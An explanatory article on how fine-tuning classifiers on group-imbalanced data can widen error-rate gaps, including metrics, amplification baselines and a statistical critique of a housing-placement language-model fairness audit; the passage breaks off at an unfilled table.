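# How fine-tuning classifiers on imbalanced data can widen error gaps for minority groups

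## What it means for fine-tuning to widen a gap between groups

Fine-tuning means training an already trained machine-learning model further on labelled examples of one task. Developers often use it to make a classifier, a program that assigns each input one of a fixed set of labels, such as "toxic" or "harmless" for an online comment, or a score of 0, 1 or 2 for a pupil's answer. The training usually aims for the fewest errors on average, so when most of the examples come from one group of people, the classifier can become more accurate overall while its errors fall more heavily on the smaller group. In *Auditing LLMs for Algorithmic Fairness in Casenote-Augmented Tabular Prediction*, Lee, Nwankwo and Zhou (2026) found this pattern in a language model that predicts housing placements for homeless people. The pattern does not always appear, and whether a result counts as an example of it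 depends partly on what one compares the fine-tuned model with.

A group here is a set of people or cases that share an attribute such as sex, race or age band. The minority group is the one with fewer training examples, regardless of its size in the population.

### How a language model becomes a classifier

A classifier's earlier layers turn the input into a representation, an internal numerical description, and the last layer turns that description into a score for each label. With only two labels, one score is enough. In the credit score example from *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016), the lender picks a threshold, and the classifier predicts that everyone who scores above it will repay.

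After pretraining, which is general training on large amounts of text, a language model can be turned into a classifier in two common ways. One is to add a small output layer with one score per label. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE the Gap*, did this with BERT, an early language model from Google, which they fine-tuned to grade short science answers by 13- and 14-year-olds in California. The other is to state the task in a prompt. Lee and colleagues wrote each client's row of data as a natural-language prompt and asked the model for a placement level from 0 to 3, both zero-shot (from instructions alone, with no task examples or further training) and after fine-tuning.

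Fine-tuning changes some or all of a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (Kim, Jo and Chae, 2026) divides the parameters into a frozen set and a learnable set. Both start from their pretrained values, and training adjusts only the learnable set, so the classifier inherits the frozen set unchanged from pretraining. Full fine-tuning adjusts nearly all the parameters, whereas the paper's method for tables of data adjusts 8,320, about 0.016% of the model. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a popular method for language models that takes little compute, leaves the original weights fixed and trains small added matrices.

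### The average loss counts each group by its share

Training needs a number for how wrong each prediction is. That number is the loss, and the standard objective is its plain average over all training examples. Wang and colleagues show what this average does when the examples come from different groups. If *n* is the total number of examples, *n*<sub>g</sub> the number from group *g*, and *L*<sub>g</sub> the average loss within that group, then

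*L* = Σ<sub>g</sub> (*n*<sub>g</sub> / *n*) · *L*<sub>g</sub>

The fraction *n*<sub>g</sub> / *n* is the group share. The gradient, which determines how each training step changes the parameters, is likewise a sum of the groups' gradients weighted by their shares. With 900 examples from one group and 100 from another, the objective is 0.9 times the majority's loss plus 0.1 times the minority's. A step that lowers the majority's loss by 0.01 and raises the minority's by 0.08 still lowers the objective by 0.009 − 0.008 = 0.001.

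A minority group's small weight in the training loss does not necessarily harm it. If one setting of the parameters minimises the loss for both groups, it also minimises the weighted sum, whatever each group's share of the data. Harm requires another condition, such as groups that need different decision rules or too few minority examples to learn from.

Overall accuracy is a weighted average too, which is why it can hide so much. Take an invented test of 1,000 cases and two possible results of fine-tuning the same model:

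| | Majority (900 cases) | Minority (100 cases) | Overall | Accuracy gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 630 correct (70%) | 66 correct (66%) | 69.6% | 4 points |
| After, result A | 810 correct (90%) | 60 correct (60%) | 87.0% | 30 points |
| After, result B | 810 correct (90%) | 76 correct (76%) | 88.6% | 14 points |

In result A, overall accuracy rises by 17.4 points even though minority accuracy falls by 6. The majority's 20-point gain adds 18 points to the overall figure, and the minority's loss subtracts 0.6. With these group shares, overall accuracy rises whenever the minority loses less than nine points for each point the majority gains.

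Result B also widens the gap, from 4 points to 14, but the classifier gets ten more minority cases right than before. The gap grew because the classifier improved even more for the majority. This may still matter, particularly where the classifier helps ration something scarce and people compete across groups, but the complaint is then that the minority fell behind. In A, the complaint is that fine-tuning made the classifier worse for the minority, so it would be odd to describe the two results in the same words.

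The size of a gap is therefore hard to interpret without the error rates of both groups. *When Entanglement Lower-Bounds Disparity* (2026) reports these rates for speech-processing models before and after a repair meant to reduce disparities. The word error rate fell from 16.1% to 14.9% for the best-served accent group and from 28.7% to 23.5% for the worst-served. The gap shrank from 12.6 percentage points to 8.6, and every accent group improved. A reader who saw only the gap could not tell whether it had shrunk just because the best-served group got worse.

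The gap can also shrink when measured as a difference but grow when measured as a ratio. If the majority's error rate falls from 20% to 5% and the minority's falls from 30% to 10%, the difference halves from 10 points to 5, but the ratio of the minority's error rate to the majority's rises from 1.5 to 2.

### Error rates behind the accuracy figure

Accuracy combines two kinds of mistake. The true positive rate is the fraction of cases with a given label that the classifier correctly identifies. The false positive rate is the fraction of cases without that label that receive it anyway. Hardt and colleagues based two widely used fairness criteria on these rates. Equal opportunity requires the same true positive rate in each group, and equalized odds also requires the same false positive rate. An error-rate gap is the difference between groups in any such measure, so its meaning depends on which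 measure is used.

Suppose the 1,000 invented cases divide as follows under result B:

| | Truly positive | Of these, labelled positive | Truly negative | Of these, labelled positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 450 | 405 | 450 | 45 |
| Minority | 30 | 18 | 70 | 12 |

The true positive rate is 90% for the majority and 60% for the minority, a gap of 30 points, which is more than twice the 14-point gap in accuracy. The false positive rates are 10% and about 17%. If a positive label brings a benefit, a qualified member of the minority is four times as likely to miss out (40% versus 10%), which readers can't tell from the accuracy gap alone.

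With more than two groups, researchers often report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where the classifier does worst. *Compositional Risk Minimization* (2024) reports it alongside average accuracy, which weights groups by their share of the test data, and group-balanced accuracy, which weights them equally. Result B has a worst-group accuracy of 76%, an average accuracy of 88.6% and a group-balanced accuracy of 83%. The spread can be much larger. Kim and colleagues ran TabPFN, a pretrained model for tabular data, on simulated data with four groups, in which the two majority groups made up 90% of the training examples. Without fine-tuning, its group-balanced accuracy was about 66% and its worst-group accuracy was about 31%.

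Worst-group accuracy also misses some problems. In result B, it rises from 66% to 76% while the gap more than triples. In *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained over 10,000 models on 12 datasets and found a trade-off between worst-group accuracy and worst-case precision, where precision is the fraction of cases given a label that truly have it. They argue for reporting several measures.

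### Too few people and too few labels

Group imbalance means unequal numbers of examples per group, while class imbalance means unequal numbers per label. The invented data have a large group imbalance, with 900 examples in one group and 100 in the other, but almost no class imbalance, with 480 positives and 520 negatives.

*Men Also Like Shopping* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2017) points out that when one label dominates, a classifier optimised only for accuracy learns to predict that label every time, because mistakes on the rare label barely lower its accuracy. This can produce an accuracy gap between groups even when the groups are equal in size. Suppose the rare label applies to 5% of one group and 20% of the other. A classifier that never predicts it is 95% accurate on the first group and 80% accurate on the second. Its true positive rate is zero for both, so there is no gap on that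 measure.

Real datasets tend to mix class imbalance and group imbalance. Among the 12 datasets that Yang and colleagues sorted by type, MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, has only group imbalance, and a set of hospital notes has only class imbalance. CivilComments, a collection of online comments, has both. Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs, has both plus a spurious correlation, in which an attribute goes with the label in the training data but not in the test data. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (2021) found large class imbalance that correlates with large group imbalance in four popular benchmarks, including MultiNLI, CivilComments and Waterbirds. Papers on these benchmarks usually define a "group" as a combination of attribute and label, so the minority group may be a rare combination rather than a set of people.

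In the grading data of Wang and colleagues, the two imbalances compound. Pupils still learning English wrote about 14% of the answers, and on the typical question fewer than 4% of their answers earned the top score. Their top-scoring answers therefore make up less than 1% of the data, so a classifier learning to recognize top answers has almost no examples from this group.

### Three baselines for amplification

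Many papers say that a model "amplifies" bias, meaning that some gap is larger than a baseline. These papers use at least three different baselines between them.

The most direct baseline is the same model before fine-tuning. Lee and colleagues compare their fine-tuned language model with its own zero-shot predictions, which is the right comparison for an organisation deciding whether to fine-tune. But a wider gap may partly reflect how bad the starting model was for everyone. A model that guesses at random among four labels is right a quarter of the time for every group, so it has no accuracy gap, and almost any learning from there can open one.

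A different approach is to train separate models for each group and see what gap they leave. Bell and Sagun (2022), in *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities*, introduced this version using accuracy, and Subramonian, Bell and colleagues (2024), in *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification*, restated it for prediction error. Write *R*<sub>1</sub> and *R*<sub>2</sub> for the expected error on groups 1 and 2, *f* for the model that learns from the pooled data, and *f*<sub>1</sub> and *f*<sub>2</sub> for models that learn from one group each. Then

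amplification = |*R*<sub>2</sub>(*f*) − *R*<sub>1</sub>(*f*)| / |*R*<sub>2</sub>(*f*<sub>2</sub>) − *R*<sub>1</sub>(*f*<sub>1</sub>)|

A ratio above 1 means the pooled model amplifies the gap, and a ratio below 1 means it reduces the gap. Subramonian and colleagues reason that the separate models show how much disparity to expect from the data alone, so any excess comes from training one model on the mixture.

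Bell and Sagun estimated the ratio for image classifiers on pairs of tasks that differed in difficulty. It was 1.19 for ResNet-18, a fairly modern network, and 0.84 for LeNet, a much older and simpler one. They kept the groups equal in size throughout, so amplification in this sense does not require group imbalance. One explanation they offer for the low figure is that the simpler models were poor at the whole task and may have performed about equally badly on every group.

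The ratio is unstable when the separate models leave almost no gap, and because it uses absolute values, it does not show a reversal in which group does worse. When the groups are unequal in size, the minority's own model has few examples to learn from. The denominator then includes part of the harm from scarce data, which can make the pooled model look good by comparison. Bell and Sagun made the groups equal in size to avoid this effect.

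The oldest of the three baselines in this literature is the set of rates in the training data. Zhao and colleagues studied a system that describes who is doing what in a photograph. Men were the cooks in 33% of the training images of cooking, but in only 16% of the system's predictions. Wang and colleagues use a simpler measure of amplification, which takes the gap between groups in how often the model predicts a label and subtracts the gap in how often the label truly applies. For their fine-tuned BERT grader, amplification ranged from 0.7 to 1.6 percentage points across five exam questions, which was small but statistically significant on each one.

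This baseline concerns prediction rates, which can change while error rates stay the same. Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Directional Bias Amplification*, imagine a classifier that detects whether a person in a picture is painting, in data where 30 of 40 women and 10 of 40 men are painting. In their example, it is right about every man and wrong about five women. If it wrongly labels five more women as painting, it exaggerates the data's association between women and painting, but if it misses five who are painting, it weakens that association. In both cases, its accuracy is 12.5 percentage points lower for women than for men.

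Wang and Russakovsky note that a perfectly accurate model has zero amplification by this standard, no matter how unequal the rates it reproduces are. *Fairness and Bias Mitigation in Computer Vision* (2024), a survey, likewise counts unequal predictions as amplification only where they depart from the rates in the training data. A score of zero does not show that a model is fair, as Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022) warn in *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*.

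The answer for Result B is different under each baseline. We assume that positives are as common in each group's training data as in the test data, and that separate models would reach 91% accuracy on the majority and 70% on the minority.

| Baseline | Gap in the baseline | Gap in the fine-tuned model | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model before fine-tuning | 4 points of accuracy | 14 points | Amplified |
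| Separate models for each group | 21 points of accuracy | 14 points | Damped (ratio 0.67) |
| Rates in the training data | 20 points in the positive rate | 20 points | Unchanged |

Fine-tuning helped the majority more than the minority, so the gap grew. Pooling the data still helped the minority, which gets 76% accuracy from the shared model and would get only 70% from a model of its own. Comparing the classifier's output with the training data shows no difference in the minority's overall rate of positive labels because the errors cancel out. The classifier misses 12 people who should have the positive label and gives it to 12 who should not, which leaves the rate at exactly 30%.

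## A housing-placement model that became more accurate and less equal

Lee and colleagues tested a language model before and after fine-tuning it on the records of homeless people in New York. Fine-tuning tripled accuracy but increased the average error-rate gap between groups about sixfold. When they repeated the comparison with summaries of outreach workers' notes in the prompt, fine-tuning more than doubled accuracy and roughly halved the average gap. They attribute the wider gap in the first comparison to the data, which contain more than four men for every woman. That explanation is reasonable, but they seem to have tested the model on so few women that chance alone could produce gaps of this size.

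### The clients and the models

The records come from Breaking Ground, a nonprofit whose outreach workers get to know people sleeping on the streets and help them apply for housing. Nwankwo, Goldkind and Zhou (2025), in *Optimal Causal Annotations*, describe the dataset. It covers 471 clients whom workers saw at least once every six months from 2019 to 2021 (Lee and colleagues give the rule as once a month). The label is the best housing placement a client reached in that period:

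| Level | Best placement reached |
|---|---|
| 0 | Streets |
| 1 | Other, such as a hospital |
| 2 | Shelter or transitional housing |
| 3 | Permanent housing |

The inputs include age range, race, the outreach programme, the number of earlier contacts with outreach workers and the best placement before 2019. Workers entered each client's gender as they perceived it or as the client disclosed it, so a few entries may be wrong.

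Lee and colleagues used Meta's Llama models in two sizes, labelled 17B and 70B (the larger has about 70 billion parameters). They ran both sizes zero-shot and also fine-tuned the 70B model. For comparison, they trained a random forest, an older method for tabular data that combines the votes of many decision trees and involves no pretraining. In some runs, the prompt also contained a summary of the client's casenotes, which workers write after each outreach attempt. The notes were short and heavily redacted.

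### Distance from the pooled rate

For each placement level, Lee and colleagues compare a group's true positive rate with the pooled rate, meaning the rate for all clients at that level. If *T*<sub>g,k</sub> is the true positive rate of group *g* at level *k*, and *T*<sub>k</sub> is the pooled rate, then

gap<sub>g,k</sub> = |*T*<sub>g,k</sub> − *T*<sub>k</sub>|

They report the mean and the largest of these gaps. This extends Hardt and colleagues' equal opportunity criterion from two labels to four. A model that satisfies the criterion at every level has a mean gap of zero.

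The pooled rate is itself a weighted average of the groups' rates, and this affects how the measure treats a small group. Let *w* be the share of men among the clients at a given level, and *d* the absolute difference between men's and women's true positive rates. A little algebra gives

women's gap = *w* · *d*  
men's gap = (1 − *w*) · *d*

With four men to each woman, *w* is 0.8. A 20-point difference between the sexes then appears as a 16-point gap for women and a 4-point gap for men, because the men's rate makes up most of the pooled rate. The measure ignores direction, so women would have the larger gap even if the model served them better. The largest gap in a table is therefore likely to belong to a small group, regardless of how well the model serves that group.

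### What fine-tuning changed

| 70B model | Accuracy | Mean gap |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot, no summaries | 0.232 | 0.012 |
| Fine-tuned, no summaries | 0.702 | 0.071 |
| Zero-shot, with summaries | 0.308 | 0.039 |
| Fine-tuned, with summaries | 0.686 | 0.021 |

Without summaries, the largest gap also rose, from 0.112 to 0.209. Lee and colleagues emphasise in their abstract that combining fine-tuning with summaries can improve accuracy and reduce disparities. But they also report in their conclusions that the fine-tuned 70B model had the highest accuracy and some of the worst fairness results.

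These averages seem to cover more than the difference between men and women. Two sexes and four levels give eight gaps. If the largest is 0.112, their plain average is at least 0.014, even if the other seven are zero. The reported average for the zero-shot model is 0.012, so it must either include other groups, such as racial ones, or weight some gaps more than others.

Lee and colleagues chart true positive rates for men and women at levels 0 and 2. Women's rates were lower than men's for most models, and the gap was largest in the fine-tuned one. Summaries tended to narrow the gap. Differences by race were smaller.

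Women probably still gained from fine-tuning. If men and women are spread over the four levels in similar proportions, and the gap for women is no larger than the largest reported gap, then women's accuracy was at most 0.232 + 0.112, or about 0.34, before fine-tuning and at least 0.702 − 0.209, or about 0.49, afterward. On these assumptions, the model got better for women but they fell further behind men, much as in result B of the invented test.

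The random forest had a mean gap of 0.071, the same as the fine-tuned language model without summaries, so the gap is probably not due to anything specific to language models. Switching to the fine-tuned model would leave the average gap unchanged for an organisation that already used a random forest, but would increase it sixfold for one that used the zero-shot model.

### How many women the test included

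Lee and colleagues report setting aside 15% of the data for testing, which would be about 71 clients. If a fifth of those clients were women, the test set included about 14 women, or three or four at each level if the levels were equally common.

None of the four accuracies in the table is possible with 71 clients. For example, the table reports 0.702, but 49 correct predictions give 0.690 and 50 give 0.704.

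The results from two prompts help to show how many clients were in the test set. When Lee and colleagues told the fine-tuned model which input had been most predictive, its accuracy without summaries fell from 0.702 to 0.697. Allowing for rounding, the true difference is between 0.004 and 0.006. If both versions were tested on the same clients, that difference must come from a whole number of people, so there were at least 167 clients. A test set of 188, which is about 40% of 471, would produce both figures and also the 0.686 for the model with summaries. The two zero-shot accuracies fit 185 instead, which could be because three of the zero-shot answers were unusable.

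This is only arithmetic on rounded figures, and averaging over several runs could also produce the same numbers, so the size of the test set remains unclear. The number of women at each level is also unclear, because the paper's confusion matrices, which tabulate true levels against predicted ones, do not separate men from women.

The uncertainty matters because each of the women's true positive rates may rest on only a few people. If four women in the test set reached permanent housing, classifying one of them differently would change the women's rate at that level by 25 points. With 16 men at the same level, it would also change the pooled rate by 5 points, so the women's gap could change by as much as 20 points. The largest gap that Lee and colleagues found after fine-tuning without summaries was 20.9 points.

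The usual measure of this uncertainty is the standard error, roughly the typical distance between a rate in a sample and the rate one would find with unlimited data. For a true positive rate *p* measured on *n* people it is

SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

For two separate groups, the standard error of the difference between their rates is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors. The table below gives this value for the two possible test sizes, assuming four equally common levels, four men to each woman and a true positive rate of 60% for both sexes.

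| | About 71 clients | About 188 clients |
|---|---|---|
| Women at each level | 4 | 9 |
| Men at each level | 16 | 36 |
| Effect of one woman on the women's rate | 25 points | 11 points |
| Standard error of the women's rate | 24 points | 16 points |
| Standard error of the difference between the sexes | 27 points | 18 points |

Even the larger test set could not reliably distinguish a model that treats men and women alike from one with a 20-point difference between them at a single level.

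### Why chance makes gaps look larger

Random error does not cancel out when absolute gaps are averaged over levels and groups, even though it usually pushes an estimate up as often as down. Suppose men and women have the same true rate, but women happen to come out 15 points ahead at one level and 15 points behind at another. The absolute differences average 15 points, even though the signed differences average zero.

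Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) proved a general version of this point in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*. By Jensen's inequality, the average of an absolute value is at least as large as the absolute value of the average, so the groups' average distance from their mean tends to overstate the true disparity. The largest distance does too, and taking a maximum adds to the problem because the group with the most extreme result is often the one most affected by chance. They also simulated 5,000 people divided equally among 5 to 150 groups, and all six summary measures they examined came out too high.

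The effect is large for the setup in the table above. Suppose a model has a true positive rate of 60% for both sexes at every level, so its true gap is zero.

| Expected result when the true gap is zero | About 71 clients | About 188 clients |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute difference between the sexes | 22 points | 15 points |
| Women's distance from the pooled rate | 18 points | 12 points |
| Mean of the women's and men's distances | 11 points | 7 points |

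Lee and colleagues measured a mean gap of 7.1 points after fine-tuning without summaries. In the larger test set, the biggest of the four women's gaps would average roughly 21 points by chance alone, almost exactly what they found.

That agreement is partly luck, since the real levels are probably not equally common and the reported averages seem to include other groups. The calculation may also exaggerate the noise. With summaries, the fine-tuned model had a mean gap of 2.1 points, well below the 7 that the table predicts for a model with no real gap. One likely reason is that some true positive rates were close to 0 or 100%, where rates vary less by chance. The calculation shows that noise could be as large as the reported effect, but not that the effect is only noise.

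Lum and colleagues also propose a correction. They measure disparity as the variance of the groups' rates minus the average squared standard error, and set any negative result to zero. For two groups, this amounts to subtracting both squared standard errors from the squared difference between the groups' rates.

Suppose the largest gap after fine-tuning, 0.209, is for women at a level with four men for every woman. The difference between the sexes is then 0.209 / 0.8, or about 26 points. The correction removes the whole difference if the level has 4 women and 16 men, but leaves about 19 points if it has 9 women and 36 men. Even 19 points is probably too high, because the calculation starts from a gap chosen for being the largest.

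Ordinary error bars would not solve the problem. They are often computed by bootstrapping, which means drawing many new samples from the test data and recalculating the measure on each. This resampling adds a second source of noise, which again inflates the measured disparity. Lum and colleagues simulated 100 groups with identical true performance, and the usual 95% bootstrap intervals for the variance contained the true value, zero, in none of 1,000 runs. Their corrected intervals contained zero more than 99% of the time.

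The correction can also change the conclusion on real data. Lum and colleagues trained a classifier to predict from 1994 US census records whether a person earned over $50,000. Under the ordinary intervals, its true positive rate appeared to differ between racial groups and between age groups. The corrected intervals included zero in both cases, so the data were compatible with no difference.

The audit's results look noisy. Lee and colleagues ran the fine-tuned 70B model with and without summaries, and with and without the hint about the most predictive input. They also reported the statistical parity gap, which compares how often the model assigns each level to each group, whether or not the assignment is right.

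| Fine-tuned 70B model | Accuracy | Mean gap, assignment rate | Mean gap, true positive rate | Largest gap, true positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 0.702 | 0.027 | 0.071 | 0.209 |
| With hint | 0.697 | 0.020 | 0.042 | 0.157 |
| With summaries | 0.686 | 0.025 | 0.021 | 0.097 |
| With summaries and hint | 0.686 | 0.032 | 0.060 | 0.470 |

Without summaries, the hint cut the mean gap in true positive rates from 0.071 to 0.042. With summaries, it almost tripled the mean gap and multiplied the largest one by nearly five, although accuracy stayed the same. Lee and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning had already taught the model how much weight to give each input, and that singling one out disrupted that weighting. That may be right, but small groups would also produce such swings, since changed predictions for a handful of women or members of a small racial group could move a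 rate this far without changing the total number of correct answers.

The assignment rates point to the same conclusion. They should be less noisy than true positive rates because they use everyone in a group, not only those at one level. Across the four versions, the mean gap in assignment rates stayed between 0.020 and 0.032, while the mean gap in true positive rates ranged from 0.021 to 0.071.

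### A weak model has little room for a gap

The zero-shot model without summaries was right 23.2% of the time, slightly less than the 25% expected from random guessing. Lee and colleagues note that the zero-shot models tended to choose level 2 (shelter or transitional housing) and suggest that a middle level may have been a "safer" choice.

A model that assigns everyone level 2 has a true positive rate of 100% at level 2 and 0% at the other three levels, for men and women alike. Every gap is zero, although the model has learned nothing about who will get housing. A model that assigns level 2 most of the time will also have small gaps, because each group's rates are close to 0% or 100%.

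Sampling error is also smaller when the true positive rate is close to zero. With nine women at a level, the standard error of their true positive rate is 16 points if the true rate is 60%, but only about 7 points if it is 5%. The model would therefore show smaller gaps before fine-tuning than after, even if it treated the sexes the same both times. Part of the rise from 0.012 to 0.071 may be extra sampling noise that appears because the fine-tuned model uses more of the labels.

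Fine-tuning did make the model use them better. Lee and colleagues report a clear improvement at level 0, the category for people who remained on the streets. A model that almost never predicts level 0 cannot be much better at identifying men in that category than women. Once it begins to recognize these cases, it can recognize more of one group than the other, revealing a difference that was already latent in the task.

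With summaries, the zero-shot model was right 30.8% of the time and already had a mean gap of 0.039, three times the gap without them, so fine-tuning had a wider gap to close. After fine-tuning, the two versions differed by only 0.016 in accuracy, which would be three people in a test set of 188, so the model with summaries did not avoid a gap by being much less accurate.

An accuracy of 0.702 may not be impressive either. *Optimal Expert Annotation for Evaluating Sequential Decision Policies from Text Records* (2026) analyses 775 street outreach clients and reports that 22.5% improved their housing placement over two years. In that group, predicting "no improvement" for everyone would be right 77.5% of the time. The audit covers different clients and a different outcome, so the two percentages are not directly comparable. Still, comparing the model with a rule that repeats each client's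 earlier placement would show how much of the gain from fine-tuning came from learning that most people's situation does not change.

The fine-tuned model's mistakes were also large. Lee and colleagues report a root-mean-square error of 1.254 levels for the plain prompt. This measure counts correct predictions as zero and gives extra weight to big misses, so if about 30% of predictions were wrong, the typical wrong one was off by about 2.3 levels. Many of the errors must then be confusions between the streets and a shelter or permanent home, which would matter most to a caseworker.

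### Did the shortage of women cause the gap?

Lee and colleagues argue that the model learned to predict men's outcomes better because it was trained on more male examples. As evidence, they point out that the racial groups were closer in size than the gender groups, and that the gaps by race were smaller than those by gender.

The comparison with race is weaker evidence than it looks. When groups are closer in size, the smallest one has more people, which reduces sampling error. It also has more weight in the pooled rate, so its own rate is closer to the pooled one. Gaps by race could therefore look smaller than gaps by gender even if the share of training examples had no effect on what the model learned. Race and gender may also differ in how strongly they relate to placement, regardless of group size.

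The ratio of men to women was the same with and without summaries, yet the mean gap after fine-tuning was 0.071 in one case and 0.021 in the other. If both figures are accurate, the shortage of women is not enough to produce a large gap. It could still contribute, for instance if the notes contain facts about each client that make up for the small number of similar women in the training data. Lee and colleagues also tried repeating women's records in the training data so that they count for more, a method called oversampling, but it did not consistently help.

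The random forest's result is compatible with their explanation, since a different method trained on the same skewed data produced the same mean gap. It is equally compatible with women's placements being harder to predict from these records. The available housing may differ for men and women, for example, or the records may omit information that matters more for women. More female examples would help little if that information is missing.

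A project in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, found a difference in the same direction without using a language model. *Preventing Eviction-Caused Homelessness through ML-Informed Distribution of Rental Assistance* (2024) describes models that select the 100 people at greatest risk of homelessness. Women's true positive rate was 0.9 times men's with a random forest and 0.87 times men's with logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up weighted inputs.

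The same models had true positive rates for Black people that were 1.34 and 1.14 times those for white people. Black people make up 14% of the county's population but averaged 60% of those who became homeless in the validation periods, so a group that is small in the population can supply most of the positive cases. The higher true positive rates may reflect models doing better for groups with more relevant examples, but they could also arise simply because Black residents at risk had higher predicted risks.

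Lee and colleagues found that one model had larger measured gaps after fine-tuning than before on one small test set, and that the change went in the opposite direction when they added summaries. They have not shown that the shortage of women caused the larger gaps, because the share of women never varied independently of everything else. Researchers have deliberately varied group shares with other classifiers and could do the same here.

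In such an experiment, researchers would fine-tune the same model on training sets of equal size that are, say, 10%, 20%, 35% and 50% women. The mix of placement levels within each sex should stay fixed, so that changing the share of women does not also change how common each label is. Researchers would test every version on the same clients, and use several random draws of training data and several training runs for each share. If the shortage of women causes the gap, women's true positive rates should rise as their share grows. Researchers should report the rates for each sex as well as the gap.

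A second set of runs would keep the number of women in the training data fixed and remove men. If women's rates improve, the men's examples were making the model worse for women. If women's rates stay the same, the problem is more likely to be too few women in the data, and collecting more of their records would help more than changing the balance.

The existing dataset is too small to do this well. Measuring a true positive rate near 60% with a standard error of 5 points requires 96 women at each level, or 384 in all, and the 471 clients include fewer than 95 women. Cross-validation would help because it uses every client for testing once. If the levels were equally common, that would give about 23 women per level, but the standard error would still be about 10 points. If half the women were kept for testing instead, about 47 would remain for training, so a training set with equal numbers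 of men and women would contain only about 94 people.

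## What other studies of fine-tuned language models found

Several other studies compare fine-tuned language models with prompted ones, mostly using data on far more people than the housing audit. Their results show no consistent pattern. Fine-tuning narrowed most of the gaps in predictions of income and credit default, but a toxicity classifier's false positives became more uneven across groups after training. Some of the largest gaps appeared in models not fine-tuned for the task.

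### Income, reoffending and credit

In *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used three standard datasets. Adult covers 48,842 people from the 1994 US census and is used to predict who earned over $50,000. COMPAS covers 6,172 criminal defendants and is used to predict who will reoffend. The third covers 30,000 bank customers, some of whom defaulted on a payment. The researchers wrote each record out as text, trained on 80% of the records and tested on the rest, which left roughly 9,000 test cases for income, 6,000 for credit and 1,200 for reoffending.

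They tested GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, both zero-shot and after fine-tuning it on the full training set. The table below compares the results. The positive label is always the favourable one (high income, no reoffending or no default), and the gaps are in percentage points.

| Task and groups | Accuracy | Gap in true positive rate | Mean of true and false positive rate gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
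| Income, by sex | 76.8% → 87.1% | 17.9 → 5.5 | 16.9 → 5.5 |
| Income, by race | 76.7% → 87.1% | 16.1 → 5.9 | 15.9 → 4.3 |
| Reoffending, by sex | 64.2% → 67.5% | 14.9 → 19.9 | 18.2 → 18.3 |
| Reoffending, by race | 64.3% → 67.5% | 77.8 → 61.8 | 62.3 → 44.8 |
| Credit, by sex | 77.9% → 82.1% | 19.4 → 0.6 | 12.4 → 1.7 |
| Credit, by age | 77.9% → 82.1% | 2.3 → 2.5 | 1.4 → 5.1 |

Both measures fell on four of the six tasks. The true positive rate gap grew between men and women on the reoffending data, and the mean gap grew between age groups on the credit data. The zero-shot model's 19-point true positive rate gap between the sexes on the credit data looks wrong, because its accuracy and recall imply that it recognised about 95% of the customers who did not default, which is too high for a gap that large. The researchers may have calculated the gap for the opposite label. The mean gap between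 the sexes, which does not depend on which label counts as positive, also fell sharply.

Li and colleagues call these groups "privileged" and "unprivileged" regardless of size, so they are not always a majority and a minority in the sense used here. Black defendants make up about half of the COMPAS records, and women outnumber men in the credit data. The income data come closest to the housing audit, with about two men for every woman.

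For income, it is possible to estimate what happened to each sex. About 31% of the men and 11% of the women in the data earned over $50,000. Combining those shares with the reported accuracy, recall and gaps, and assuming that men had the higher rate on both measures, gives these figures:

| Estimated rate | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| High earners whom the model recognised | 79% → 65% | 61% → 59% |
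| Other people whom it wrongly labelled high earners | 29% → 7% | 13% → 2% |

The estimates also reproduce the reported difference in how often the model predicted a high income for men and for women, which was 26 percentage points before fine-tuning and 17 after. They suggest that the true positive rate gap closed because the rate for men fell, not because the model got better at recognising high-earning women. Fine-tuning mainly made the model predict a high income less often, which still raised its overall accuracy for women from about 84% to 94%.

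Fine-tuning increased the ratio between men's and women's false positive rates, even though the difference shrank from 16 percentage points to 5.5. Among people who were not high earners, men were about 2.2 times as likely as women to be wrongly labeled high-income before fine-tuning, and nearly four times as likely afterward.

### Fine-tuning against examples and older methods

Li and colleagues also tried eight few-shot methods, which put 16 labelled examples in the prompt, some of them chosen to balance the groups. Fine-tuned models had significantly smaller gaps in 13 of 18 comparisons with these methods.

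That figure overstates the benefit of ordinary fine-tuning. The average reductions reported with it, 42% to 54% depending on the measure, cover models fine-tuned on data that the researchers had first altered to reduce bias. They also include a second model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, although all the prompting results came from GPT-4o-mini. With ordinary fine-tuning, GPT-4o-mini's true positive rate gap averaged 16.0 points over the six tasks, compared with 15.2 for the eight example-based methods. The racial gap on the reoffending data dominates both averages, and without it, ordinary fine-tuning has a slightly smaller average gap.

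Fine-tuning brought no significant fairness gain in any of the 18 comparisons with traditional classifiers that used methods to reduce bias. Compared with traditional classifiers without those methods, the fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini had a smaller true positive rate gap on five of six tasks. The exception was again race on the reoffending data, where its gap was 61.8 points and the traditional classifiers averaged 23.6.

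Qwen's gap on that task was only 11.7 points after training on the same kind of records, though Qwen was also 3 points less accurate. The size of the gap after fine-tuning therefore depends on more than the data, and much of the difference between 62 points and 12 must come from the pretrained model or how it responds to training.

The significance tests deserve some caution. For fine-tuning, Li and colleagues used a single data split and ran the evaluation three times on the same test cases, so the repeats do not measure how much the gap would change with a different sample of people.

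Cherepanova, Lee and colleagues, in *Improving LLM Group Fairness on Tabular Data via In-Context Learning*, describe an earlier comparison by Liu and colleagues with a similar outcome. Language models had larger disparities than traditional models on tabular data, and neither adding examples to the prompt nor fine-tuning fully closed the gap between the two.

### Why balanced test sets can give smaller gaps

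Earlier studies of prompted models had reported more encouraging results. Li and colleagues suspected this was because those studies often tested on equal numbers of people from each group and with each label. To check, they ran the same prompting methods on balanced samples of the income data and on samples that kept its natural proportions, with 512 people in each sample.

| Average over eight prompting methods | Balanced sample | Natural sample |
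|---|---|---|
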